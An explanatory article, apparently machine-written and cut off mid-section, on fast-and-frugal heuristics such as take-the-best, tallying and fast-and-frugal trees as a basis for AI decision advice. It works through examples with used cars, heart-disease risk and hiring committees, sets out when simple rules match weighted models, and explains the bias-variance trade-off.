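# Fast-and-frugal heuristics as a basis for AI decision advice

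## What fast-and-frugal heuristics are and how AI advice can use them

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are short decision rules that use a few pieces of information, either in a fixed order or by simple counting, and ignore the rest. Psychologists have studied them since the 1990s, mainly to find out how people decide with limited time and knowledge. AI advice, meaning a computer model's recommendation to a person who then makes the decision, can also take this form. For instance, a hospital doctor might receive three questions to ask about a patient's heart instead of a risk score that she has no practical way to recompute.

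### Cues, validity and the parts of a rule

A cue is a piece of information about a case or an option that helps to predict something not yet known. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) worked with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One of their cues was whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. Among all pairs of cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city has such a team, the city with the team is larger in 87% of cases. This percentage is the cue's validity, calculated as C/(C + W), where C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions from the cue across those pairs.

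Validity is calculated only from pairs in which the cue differs, so a cue can be highly valid and still be of little use. Being the national capital has a validity of 100% in the German data, but because there is only one capital, the cue differs between the two cities in only about 2% of pairs, compared with 30% for the soccer cue.

A fast-and-frugal heuristic has three parts, which Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer call building blocks in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (2022): a search rule (which information to look up, and in what order), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (what to conclude). They contrast this with one-word labels such as "availability", which leave at least one of these parts unspecified. When all three are specified, a programmer can simulate the heuristic and a researcher can find out where it goes wrong. The table describes four rules this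 way. Tallying and the weighted additive rule have the same search and stopping rules and differ only in their decision rules.

| Rule | Search | Stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Look up cues from most to least valid | Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ | Choose the option that this cue favours; guess if no cue differs |
| Tallying | Look up all cues, in any order | Stop when no cue is left | Choose the option with more cues in its favour; guess if there is a tie |
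| Weighted additive rule | Look up all cues, in any order | Stop when no cue is left | Multiply each cue by its weight, add the results, choose the higher total |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | Ask yes-or-no questions in a fixed order | Stop at the first answer that has an exit | Make the decision attached to that exit |

Take-the-best chooses between two options, while a fast-and-frugal tree sorts a single case into one of two classes. Tallying and the weighted additive rule can do either, but they need a cutoff to classify a single case. Wang and colleagues' example of tallying with a cutoff is the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", a list of 13 equally weighted true-or-false statements about the party in power. If eight or more are true, the forecast is that the party will keep the presidency.

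### One pair of options, two answers

Suppose a buyer wants to know which of two used cars, X and Y, will run longer before needing a major repair. She has four cues, whose validities are invented for this example.

| Cue | Validity | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete service record | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Only one previous owner | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Low mileage | 0.65 | no | yes |
| Kept in a garage | 0.60 | no | yes |

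With take-the-best, she looks at the service record first, finds that the cars differ, and chooses X without checking the owners, the mileage or the garage. Under this rule, those cues could not have changed her choice. With tallying, she counts one cue for X and three for Y, and chooses Y.

The weighted additive rule can choose either option, depending on the weights. If she uses the validities as weights, Y wins by 1.95 to 0.80. If she uses the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, X wins by 8 to 7. The second set is noncompensatory, meaning each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, so the lower-ranked cues together can never outweigh a higher-ranked one. Take-the-best is noncompensatory in the same sense. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, for yes-or-no cues, a weighted additive rule with such weights always makes the same choices as take-the-best. However, the weighted rule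 requires its user to look up every cue first.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein give a pair of cities that shows further differences between the rules. Take-the-best picks city *a*. Tallying picks *b*, by three points to two, and so does tallying with validities as weights, by 2.3 to 1.7. Both tallies give negative cue values zero points. If negative values subtract points instead, the unweighted count is a tie and the weighted count favors *a*, by 1.0 to 0.8. How a linear model scores negative values can therefore matter as much as how it weights the cues, which is easy to overlook when people treat "the" linear model as a single competitor.

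None of this shows which car will last longer, because that depends on what used cars are actually like, for example on whether a service record really carries that much more information than the other three cues. Researchers use the term ecological rationality for the view that how good a rule is depends on the environment in which people use it.

### A patient and three questions

In a fast-and-frugal tree every question has at least one answer that ends the search with a decision, and the last question has two. Ordinary decision trees have no such restriction and can grow to dozens of questions. The following tree, from Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, a paper that introduced free software for building such trees, classifies patients as being at high or low risk of heart disease:

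1. Does the thallium scan (a nuclear imaging test of blood flow into the heart) show a fixed or reversible defect? If yes, high risk. If no, go on.
2. Does the patient have chest pain of any type, whether typical angina, atypical angina or non-anginal pain? If yes, low risk. If no, go on.
3. Does fluoroscopy (a continuous X-ray) show at least one coloured major vessel? If yes, high risk. If no, low risk.

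The example patient is a 65-year-old woman with a normal thallium scan, atypical angina and one coloured vessel. The scan is normal, so the doctor goes on to the second question. She has atypical angina, so the doctor classifies her as low-risk and stops without considering the coloured vessel.

For comparison, Phillips and colleagues print a logistic regression for the same task. This is a weighted additive rule with one more step at the end, which turns the total into a probability *p*:

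ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −2.76 + 1.53 × sex − 1.91 × non-anginal pain − 2.12 × typical angina + 0.02 × resting blood pressure + 1.24 × number of coloured vessels

They report a 70.7% probability for this woman, which puts her at high risk if the threshold is 50%. They leave out her blood pressure, but the figure comes out exactly if it is 120 and sex is coded as 0 for women. The log-odds are then −2.76 + 2.40 + 1.24 = 0.88, which corresponds to 70.7%.

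The two models disagree about her. The coloured vessel, which a doctor using the tree never looks at, tips the regression to high risk. Without it, the sum falls to −0.36, a probability of about 41%, which is low risk. The models also use different information. The regression has no term for the thallium scan, which comes first in the tree. It also has no term for atypical angina, so this woman gets the same score as she would with no chest pain at all, while in the tree her angina makes her low-risk. She is an invented case with no known outcome, so finding out which model is better would require counting their errors over many real patients.

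The rule can miss a sick patient by classifying them as healthy, or raise a false alarm by classifying a healthy patient as sick. Which error a tree makes more often depends heavily on its exit structure, meaning which answer to each question ends the search and what decision follows. If the second exit is reversed, a patient without chest pain counts as high-risk at once, and a patient with chest pain goes on to the third question. The questions and their order stay the same, but our woman now reaches the fluoroscopy result and is classified as high-risk. A tree like this, in which every early exit leads to "high risk", tends to have few misses and many false alarms. Three questions allow four exit structures, and choosing among them is part of building a tree from data.

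Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) state in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* that every fast-and-frugal tree gives the same classifications as a weighted additive rule with some set of noncompensatory weights and a threshold. For the original heart-disease tree, one such rule gives 4 points for a defect on the scan, 2 for the absence of chest pain and 1 for any coloured vessel, and classifies a patient as high-risk if the total exceeds 2. The woman in our example scores 1, so she is not high-risk. Woike and colleagues add that the tree and the rule match only in their output. Someone who computes the score needs all three test results for every patient, while someone who follows the tree often needs only one or two. This difference matters a lot in practice when the third test is invasive or expensive.

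### From Simon to "psychological AI"

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon began this line of work in the 1940s and 1950s. He objected to theories in which a decision maker surveys every option, estimates every probability and then picks the best. Real people have limited time, knowledge and computing power, and Simon called reasoning within those limits bounded rationality. One of his models was satisficing, in which a person goes through the options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. He also held that rational behaviour depends on both the structure of the task and the abilities of the actor, which he compared to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

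Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, notes that Simon sketched satisficing but never tested how well it could perform. Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test on take-the-best in 1996. They asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that should beat it, tried a selection of them on the city question, and reported that take-the-best matched or outperformed each one. This is partly because a rule with little to estimate picks up little noise from a small sample. Research on tallying began earlier, in the 1970s, when Robyn Dawes, Robin Hogarth and their co-authors found that equal weights could predict as well as the fitted weights of a regression, though few people took the result seriously at the time. Laura Martignon and three colleagues introduced and defined fast-and-frugal trees in 2003, although Mandeep Dhami and others had used similar models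 a little earlier. *Classification in the Wild* (2020), by Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and two co-authors, then connected the research on heuristics with machine learning.

Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded, see heuristics mainly as the source of people's systematic departures from logic and probability theory. They count such a departure as an error in itself, whereas fast-and-frugal researchers judge a rule by how often it gives the right answer in the environment where people use it.

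In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) applies the idea to machines, defining psychological AI as the use of psychological principles in the design of algorithms. He does not present the idea as new. Simon wanted to make computers intelligent by formalising the heuristics of human experts, and when he and Allen Newell first tried out their program, the Logic Theorist, they had Simon's wife, children and graduate students carry out the subroutines by hand. Gigerenzer adds a "stable-world principle", under which complex algorithms work best on well-defined, stable problems with plenty of data, such as chess, and psychological AI is for problems that are ill-defined or liable to change. He treats this as a hypothesis and mentions one exception. In Tetris, which is well-defined, a structure that favours simple rules has helped to speed up learning algorithms.

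### The rule as model, as description and as procedure

A heuristic can enter AI advice in three ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The simplest way for AI advice to use a fast-and-frugal heuristic is to make the heuristic itself the model. A learning algorithm builds a tree from past cases, and the recommendation comes from that tree alone. For example, *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) uses an algorithm that grows candidate fast-and-frugal trees one step at a time and keeps the tree that scores best on its objective. That tree then determines who gets which treatment. Gigerenzer wants developers to start with this approach by default and add complexity only where it makes the advice substantially more accurate. The relevant measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases that weren't used to build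 the rule.

Alternatively, a complex model produces the recommendation and a simple rule describes what that model does. The literature on explainable AI calls this a post hoc explanation. It is usually reported with its fidelity, which is how often the simple rule gives the same answer as the complex model. Gigerenzer is sceptical of the whole approach because the explanation may not reflect what the system is actually doing. Suppose a hospital used the heart-disease regression to advise its doctors and the tree to explain that advice. For the 65-year-old woman, the advice would be "high risk" but the explanation would lead to "low risk", and the doctor would notice the contradiction. For a man with a defect on his thallium scan, no chest pain and two coloured vessels, both models give "high risk", so his case counts towards fidelity. But the explanation from the tree would be the scan result,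 which the regression doesn't use. High fidelity makes contradictions like the woman's rare, but it doesn't prevent wrong explanations like the man's.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system searches for a procedure that people then carry out themselves, perhaps without a computer. People have long written such procedures for one another. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* (Martignon, Erickson and Viale, 2022) shows a small tree for deciding quickly who needed a hospital bed during the Covid pandemic, based on statements by doctors in Tübingen. It combined three features, including low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure. Gigerenzer's article describes an older example. After the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had a few eminent mathematicians devise formulas for new logarithmic and trigonometric tables, and 70 to 80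 unskilled workers carried out the additions and multiplications. In this kind of AI advice, the system does the mathematicians' job of devising the procedure.

A procedure for people should be judged by how accurate it is when they use it, with slips, shortcuts and missing test results, rather than by how accurate it would be if a machine applied it perfectly. A simpler procedure may therefore do better than a more refined one that its users keep getting wrong. Before the system starts searching for a procedure, the designer has to tell it what users can do (say, answer at most three questions, with no arithmetic and only facts available at the bedside).

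### When a rule is human-compatible

The word "transparent" understates how simple AI advice of this sort is meant to be. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a literature review, adopts a common definition under which a model is transparent if a person can understand it without a separate explanation. Its examples include both decision trees and linear regression. The formula with the 0.02 for blood pressure could therefore count as transparent, as could the three questions, but hardly anyone would want to calculate the formula at a bedside.

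A stricter standard, and one that researchers can test, is to call a rule human-compatible if the people who receive it can do four things:

1. Carry it out. Give people the rule and a set of cases, and count how often they arrive at the answer that the rule prescribes.
2. Predict its answer. Show them a new case before the advice appears and ask what the advice will be, then change one fact and ask again.
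3. See which cue decided. Show them a case together with the advice, and ask which piece of information settled it.
4. Know when to overrule it. Include some cases in which the rule is wrong for a reason that they could notice. Count the wrong answers they let through and also the right answers they overturn.

Phillips and colleagues write that people can apply the heart-disease tree "in the head" and that anyone can understand it. That is plausible for a tree with three questions, but the experiments in their paper are computer simulations on ten data sets, which test how well trees predict. Finding out whether people can follow such rules requires studies with people. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares how well users understand explanations based on rules and on weights.

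The rules differ on the third condition. With take-the-best or a tree, the deciding cue is the last one the person looked at. With tallying, there may be no deciding cue. Car Y wins by three to one, and would still win by two to one if any one of its advantages disappeared, so the buyer can see the count but cannot point to a single fact that settled it. In the regression, the coloured vessel determined the result for the 65-year-old woman, but finding that out required a second calculation without the vessel.

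Overruling is the hardest of the four. If the woman's doctor already has the fluoroscopy result on file, she may see a coloured vessel that the tree left out when it reached "low risk". If she overrules the tree whenever a lower-ranked cue points the other way, she is replacing it with a compensatory rule of her own, whose accuracy nobody has measured. She has better grounds for overruling when something outside the tree casts doubt on its result, such as a poor-quality scan or a condition that was rare or absent in the data behind the tree.

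To judge that, she needs some idea of why the rule works, which she can't get just by tracing its steps. Martignon and colleagues describe a fictional Dr. Devlin, who must be able to explain to patients and colleagues how the evidence led to her decision. With the heart-disease tree she could do so in one sentence, but one step will puzzle many patients, because chest pain leads straight to "low risk" and its absence leads to a further test. If Dr. Devlin can recite that step but can't say what in the data produced it, she will also find it hard to tell which patients it does not fit.

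## Judging whether a task suits a simple rule

Dr. Devlin could explain her tree better if she knew when a short rule can perform as well as one that uses more information. Suppose someone knew the true weight of every cue, as if from unlimited data, and outcomes followed the weighted sum. No rule using the same cues could then beat the weighted additive rule, and take-the-best or tallying could at most make the same choices with less work. In some environments they do, and in others they come very close. Real samples are limited, so weights estimated from them contain errors, which can improve the simple rule's relative performance. The conditions below don't depend on those errors.

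### Weights that later cues cannot overturn

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) credits Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage with proving that take-the-best always makes the same choices as a rule with noncompensatory weights, provided the cues are yes-or-no and the weights decrease in the order that take-the-best checks the cues.

In the proof, X is the option favoured by the first cue on which the two options differ, so take-the-best chooses X. All earlier cues add the same amount to both totals, so they cancel out. The deciding cue puts X ahead by its weight *w*. At worst, every remaining cue favours Y, but their weights sum to less than *w*, so X still has the higher total. If the options don't differ on any cue, the totals are equal and both rules guess.

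Take-the-best and the weighted sum therefore always agree with the noncompensatory weights from the used-car example (8, 4, 2 and 1), but they can disagree with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If only the first cue favours X and the other three favour Y, take-the-best chooses X, but the weighted sum favours Y by 6 to 4.

Such disagreements are rarer than one might expect. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 profiles, which form 120 pairs. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, take-the-best and the weighted sum choose different options in only three of those pairs. In five more, the weighted sum ties, while take-the-best picks one option. Whether this matters depends on how often those eight pairs occur in practice.

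The proof fails for cues measured on a scale. Suppose two cues run from 0 to 1 and have weights of 8 and 4. X leads by 0.1 on the first cue, which is worth 0.8 points, and Y leads by 0.5 on the second, which is worth 2 points. Although the weights are noncompensatory, the weighted sum favours Y, while take-the-best stops at the first cue and chooses X.

A related condition uses cue validities instead of weights. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) credits it to Katsikopoulos and Martignon. It converts each validity *v* to odds, *v*/(1 − *v*), and assumes that the cues are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known which option is better, knowing what one cue indicates does not help predict what another will. Take-the-best is then optimal if each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all later cues.

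This gives a provisional answer for the two used cars. The service record, with a validity of 0.80, gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of car X. The other three cues favour car Y, with odds of 2.33, 1.86 and 1.5 to 1. If the cues are conditionally independent, those three odds multiply to 6.5, and the probability that Y is the better car is 6.5/(6.5 + 4), or about 62%. Take-the-best, which chooses X, would then get this pair wrong more often than not. The service record would need a validity above 0.87 to outweigh the other three cues.

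### Simple and cumulative dominance

The weights hardly matter when one option has simple dominance over another, meaning it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. If X has the values yes, yes, no and Y has yes, no, no, then X wins under take-the-best, tallying and any set of positive weights. The user only has to know which value of each cue is better.

Checking for cumulative dominance also requires knowing the order of the cue weights, but not their size. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) gives the example of a hiring committee whose members agree on which qualities matter more but not on how much more. The committee would put the qualities in order of importance and keep a running total for each of two candidates. A candidate who is never behind, and is ahead at least once, cumulatively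 dominates the other.

Suppose that candidate A has the values 1, 0, 1 and candidate B has 0, 1, 1. A's running totals are 1, 1, 2 and B's are 0, 1, 2, so A cumulatively dominates B, although B is better on the second quality. To see why this settles the matter, let *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ be A's lead after one, two and three cues. The difference between the weighted totals is then

(*w*₁ − *w*₂)*D*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)*D*₂ + *w*₃*D*₃

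If no weight is larger than the one before it, no bracket is negative. If A is never behind, no lead is negative either, so B cannot come out ahead. Take-the-best always chooses a cumulatively dominant option. Tallying never favors the other option, but it can end in a tie, as it does here at two points each.

The argument doesn't apply when one candidate scores 1, 0, 0 and the other scores 0, 1, 1. Their running totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 2. The first candidate is ahead at the start and the second is ahead at the end, so the committee has to discuss the actual weights.

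With many cues, simple dominance becomes too rare to explain why simple rules do well. If coin flips decided every cue value, 72% of option pairs with three cues would show simple dominance or have identical profiles, but only 11% of pairs with ten cues would. For cumulative dominance, the figures are 97% and 67%. Baucells and colleagues find that cumulative dominance is even more common when an option's cue values are positively correlated, so that a candidate who is good in one respect tends to be good in others.

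Katsikopoulos (2013), in *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?*, finds that as options are added, performance first falls and then rises towards perfection for an extended version of take-the-best that eliminates options cue by cue. It rises because, with enough options, one is likely to have every desired attribute.

### How often the conditions hold in real data

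Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, looked for these conditions in 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, business, ecology and sport, with 3 to 21 cues each. The benchmark was a weighted additive rule fitted by a regression that penalizes large weights. Şimşek analysed the original data, which were mostly numeric, and then repeated the analysis after splitting each numeric cue at its median into a yes-or-no cue. The table gives averages across the data sets.

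| Condition | Original data | Yes-or-no versions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance or equivalent options (share of pairs) | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance or equivalent options (share of pairs) | 58% | 87% |
| First differing cue and weighted sum lead to the same decision (share of pairs) | 83% | 93% |
| Noncompensatory weights (share of fitted rules) | – | 17% |

The last two rows are the most useful for a practitioner. Noncompensatory weights were uncommon, and in 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% of the fitted rules had them. Gigerenzer and colleagues likewise found them in only 4 of 20 data sets. Yet take-the-best, which decides on the first differing cue, gave the same answer as the weighted sum in 93% of pairs, because the later cues seldom outweighed that first one. A designer who looked only at the weights would therefore reject take-the-best for many tasks that suit it.

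Deciding on the first differing cue was on average 97.6% as accurate as the weighted rule on the yes-or-no data, and 93.5% as accurate on the original data. On one of the original data sets, however, it was only 51.4% as accurate. Since the weighted rule was never more than 98% accurate, the one-cue rule was right there in at most about half the pairs, which is no better than tossing a coin. A good average across 51 data sets therefore justifies testing a simple rule on a new task, but not using it untested.

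These results make simple rules look slightly better than they are, for two reasons. Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the fitted weighted rule, so the figures show what a simple rule could achieve with a good order, but not how it does when someone has to find the order another way. Splitting the cues at the median also lowered the weighted rule's average accuracy from 79% to 74%, which partly explains why the simple rules came so close to it on yes-or-no data.

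### When counting is enough

If the true weights are equal, tallying is the same as the weighted additive rule, so it loses nothing by ignoring them. Gigerenzer and Brighton, drawing on work by Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia, say that tallying suits environments where cue validities vary little and redundancy is low.

When cues are redundant, a tally can count the same fact several times. Car Y had a single previous owner, had low mileage and had been kept in a garage, but all three may come from a careful retired driver who seldom went out. In that case the tally is closer to one to one than three to one, and the 62% in favour of Y is also too high, because that calculation assumed independent cues.

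Elsewhere in the same article, however, Gigerenzer and Brighton list correlated cues among the conditions in which tallying succeeds. The two statements are compatible because they compare tallying with different methods. The second compares it with regression, which has trouble estimating separate weights for overlapping cues from a small sample. Redundancy is therefore a reason to prefer tallying to a fitted regression, and take-the-best to tallying.

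The number of cues matters too. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce if there are no more yes-or-no cues than log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of options in the whole set. With fewer cues than that, some options must share the same profile. They report that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most scarce environments with under 1,000 options, because a count of few cues leaves little room for one cue to make up for another. Tallying improves as cues are added, but the boundary isn't sharp. Their data on homelessness in 50 US cities have six cues, slightly above log₂ 50 (about 5.6), and take-the-best still predicted new cases better than tallying.

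*On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) ranks task features by importance for choices between two options with three cues. The pattern of the cues' true weights comes first and determines which rule suits the task. Redundancy and noise come next and determine how much the choice of rule matters, since both shrink the differences between rules. *Regions of rationality* (2006), by the same researchers, reaches a similar conclusion for larger sets of options, where choosing the right rule can matter a lot if the cues are only weakly correlated.

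Fasolo, McClelland and Todd simulated choices among 21 options with six attributes. When the attributes had unequal weights, a single attribute captured at least 90% of the total utility. When attributes were negatively correlated, as with flats, where the cheap ones tend to be small, equal weighting improved with each attribute added. Tallying only a few attributes is therefore risky for choices that consist mainly of trade-offs.

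### Where cue-by-cue rules fail

All the results so far come from comparing simple rules with a weighted sum. If the weighted sum describes the task poorly, matching it has little value.

For example, a machine might sort bolts and nuts into pairs. A bolt fits a nut if both have metric threads or both have imperial threads, and the four combinations are equally common. Knowing only the bolt's thread type leaves the chance of a fit at 50%, as does knowing only the nut's, but knowing both always determines whether they fit.

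Tallying metric parts can't show whether a bolt and nut match, because matching pairs score 0 or 2 and mixed pairs score 1, so no single cutoff separates them. Unequal weights don't help. Let *b* and *n* be the weights for a metric bolt and a metric nut, and let a total above the cutoff *t* mean "fits". The imperial pair scores 0, so *t* must be negative. Both mixed pairs must score at or below *t*, so *b* and *n* are each at most *t*. The metric pair then scores at most 2*t*, which is below *t* because *t* is negative, so the rule wrongly rejects it. Reversing the decision, so that a low total means "fits", leads to the same contradiction.

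A fast-and-frugal tree gets three of the four combinations right. It can check the bolt, return "does not fit" if the bolt is imperial, and check the nut only if the bolt is metric. An ordinary decision tree checks the nut in both cases and gets all four right. Someone who builds the fast-and-frugal tree by ranking cues one at a time would probably never find it, since each cue looks worthless alone.

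Whether a simple rule fails depends on how the designer has described the case. The cue "same type of thread?" solves the task with one question. Similarly, because body temperature is dangerous when too high or too low, "outside the normal range" is a better cue than the number itself. An interaction therefore rules out simple rules only until someone finds it and turns it into a cue, though dozens of interactions would make the list of cues too long to be simple. Milder interactions, in which a cue matters more in some cases than in others but always points the same way, cause much less error, and a weighted sum often approximates them well.

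Before a simple rule can be applied to images or free text, someone or something has to extract the cues. A chest X-ray consists of millions of pixels, and no single pixel indicates illness the way low oxygen saturation does. Similarly, the first question in the heart-disease tree can be answered only after a specialist has read the thallium scan.

If an AI system reads the scan, its errors pass into the rule. Suppose that a yes-or-no finding, when read correctly, gives the right diagnosis for 85% of patients, and that the system misreads it at random for 10% of them. The finding the doctor receives then gives the right diagnosis for 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15%, or 78%, of patients. Errors in the first cue are especially harmful in take-the-best or a tree, because later cues cannot correct them. The doctor can also follow every step of the rule without noticing that its first input is wrong, so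 she needs access to the scan as well as the extracted answer.

### The objection that one must know the environment first

Choosing a rule by these conditions seems to require the knowledge that a simple rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who can verify that the weights are noncompensatory must already know the weights and could use them. Hogarth and Karelaia make a version of this point when they write that heuristics are easy to use but require "maps" that show when to use each one.

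People may be able to learn from feedback which rule suits a task. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants acted as bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues, such as profitability. After 24 pairs without feedback, they began to see the correct answers. Take-the-best determined about 90% of these answers for one group, and a weighted additive rule did for the other. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more frequent in the first group and less frequent in the second. The experiment shows that people can adapt without anyone explaining the environment to them. But participants got the answers immediately, while a real bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether the companies it turned down would have defaulted.

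Another reply is that partial knowledge of the task is often enough. The hiring committee needed only the order of the qualities, and simple dominance requires knowing only whether each quality counts for or against an option. Choosing the wrong rule may also matter little, since Hogarth and Karelaia found that sensible rules disagreed in only 8% to 30% of the cases they examined. The objection also applies to the weighted rule, because people who combine cues in their heads need to know the weights and apply them consistently. The same researchers analysed some 250 judgement tasks and concluded that people who do this generally do worse than a well-chosen heuristic unless they are unusually good at it.

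The objection is much weaker for AI advice if past cases with known outcomes exist. The designer can then use as much computing power as necessary to study the environment and give the doctor only the finished rule. She doesn't need the weights to use the tree, just as she doesn't need to know how the thallium scanner works. If she can carry out the shorter rule and it gives nearly the same answers, having the weights is no reason to make her use them.

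Without such data, the objection stands, because a designer who has only expert opinion can't know whether the conditions hold. That designer should choose a rule that requires little knowledge. Tallying needs only the direction of each cue. Another possibility, which Gigerenzer and Brighton take from Karelaia's work, is to keep checking cues until two favour the same option. This works well when the user knows little about the validities and cues are easy to look up, and the order of the cues has little effect on how well it works.

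### A checklist for the practitioner

The following checks require past cases with known outcomes, and the designer holds some of these back for testing. For tasks that classify single cases, the designer applies the checks to cases instead of pairs and compares classifications instead of choices.

1. Write down the cues and have two people code the same cases independently. If they cannot agree on a short list or on the values, no simple rule is ready for use. If another system extracts the cues, measure its error rate separately, beginning with the cue that will come first in the rule.

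2. Estimate the best result that any rule could achieve with these cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues do this by memorising the outcomes for every cue profile and always choosing the profile with the better record. Across 20 data sets, this was right for 85% of known pairs on average. A low figure speaks against every rule, simple or complex, and in favour of looking for better cues. A high figure means little if most profiles occur only once, because the method has then simply memorised the cases.

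3. On held-out cases, compare the weighted additive rule with a model that can use interactions, such as an ensemble of decision trees. If the flexible model is clearly more accurate, this speaks against take-the-best, tallying and the weighted rule alike. Look for the combination of cues that gives it the advantage, add that combination as a new cue, and repeat the comparison.

4. Count the pairs in which one option simply or cumulatively dominates the other. If these are nearly all the pairs, the choice between rules hardly affects accuracy, and the designer can choose the rule that its users find easiest.

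5. In the remaining pairs, count how often the first differing cue leads to the same choice as the weighted sum. Frequent agreement speaks for take-the-best or, when classifying single cases, a fast-and-frugal tree. Weights that fail the noncompensatory test are not a reason to reject either of them.

6. Count how often tallying agrees with the weighted sum in the same pairs. If it agrees more often than the first differing cue does, and the cues have similar validities and little overlap, this speaks for tallying.

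7. If neither simple rule agrees with the weighted sum often enough, check which of them is right when they differ. If it is usually the weighted sum, the task involves real trade-offs, and a weighted rule with a calculator or a printed points table is the better choice. How much agreement is enough depends on the cost of a wrong decision: a 5% difference may be acceptable when choosing a used car but not when deciding who gets a hospital bed.

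## Why ignoring information can improve predictions

Most of the conditions so far involve comparing a simple rule with a weighted sum whose weights are already known. When a designer must estimate the weights from only a few past cases, the estimates can be so inaccurate that a rule without weights predicts better.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a designer takes a sample of past cases, builds a rule from it and uses the rule to predict a new case. A different sample would have given her a slightly different rule, and so a different prediction. Averaged over all the samples she might have drawn, her error is

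expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between a forecaster's average prediction for a given kind of case and the true average outcome. Variance is how widely her predictions scatter around their average from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict from the available cues.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted those 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. They then invented a town whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve is biased because it can't reproduce that shape, but it still predicted better than a degree-10 curve, which could reproduce the shape but also fitted the noise in each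 sample.

The same thing happens with cue weights. Suppose two uncorrelated cues, each coded +1 or −1, have true weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and the noise variance is 1. A rule that fixes both weights at 1 is right when the cues agree and off by 0.4 when they disagree, so its squared bias averages 0.08. Its variance is zero because it doesn't use the sample. A regression has no bias, but estimating two weights from *n* cases gives it a variance of 2/*n* (if the four combinations of cue values are equally common in the sample). That is 0.17 after 12 cases and 0.02 after 100. The two rules have the same expected error at 25 cases, and the fixed weights predict better with fewer. If the noise variance were 4, the regression would need 100 cases to match the fixed weights.

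Variance also explains why a "greedy" version of take-the-best can predict less accurately than the ordinary one, even though it takes account of overlap between cues. Both versions pick the same first cue, but the greedy one then ranks the remaining cues only on the pairs that the first cue leaves undecided, and so on down the list. Each further cue is therefore chosen using fewer pairs. If every cue settles half of the remaining pairs, a sample of 20 pairs leaves ten for choosing the second cue and five for the third.

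Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the greedy and ordinary versions of take-the-best in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. The greedy version predicted better in the first, which had uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory weights, and the ordinary version did better in the second, where the cues overlapped heavily. Bias contributed almost nothing to either result. Ordinary take-the-best had no bias in the first environment and still predicted worse, so noncompensatory weights do not guarantee that it will beat its competitors on a small sample.

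Ordinary take-the-best mostly does better than the greedy version on real data. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) compared the two on 63 data sets as the number of training pairs grew. On 35 data sets, the ordinary version was ahead at some training sizes and never behind. The same was true of the greedy version on only four. There was no difference on 22, and on the remaining two the greedy version started behind and finished ahead.

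### How quickly a rule can learn its cues

Squared error suits predictions of a quantity, such as a temperature. When a rule only has to choose between two options, an error in a weight matters only if it changes the choice. The most damaging mistake is then getting a cue's direction wrong, such as treating high mileage as a good sign. Şimşek and Buckmann worked out how many examples it takes to avoid this mistake.

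A pair of options is informative if the options differ in both the cue and the outcome. Suppose a cue points to the right option in 70% of such pairs, but the learner doesn't know which way it points. She looks at some informative pairs, picks the direction that holds in most of them, and flips a coin if there is a tie.

After one pair, she has the right direction with probability 0.7. She then decides a new pair correctly 70% of the time if her direction is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, so her expected accuracy is

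0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

After three pairs, she has the right direction if at least two of them pointed the right way. The probability of that is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and her expected accuracy is

0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.614

| Informative pairs | Probability of the right direction | Expected accuracy on a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
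| No limit | 100% | 70.0% |

A second pair would add nothing, because it would either agree with the first or produce a tie. The same is true of every even-numbered pair.

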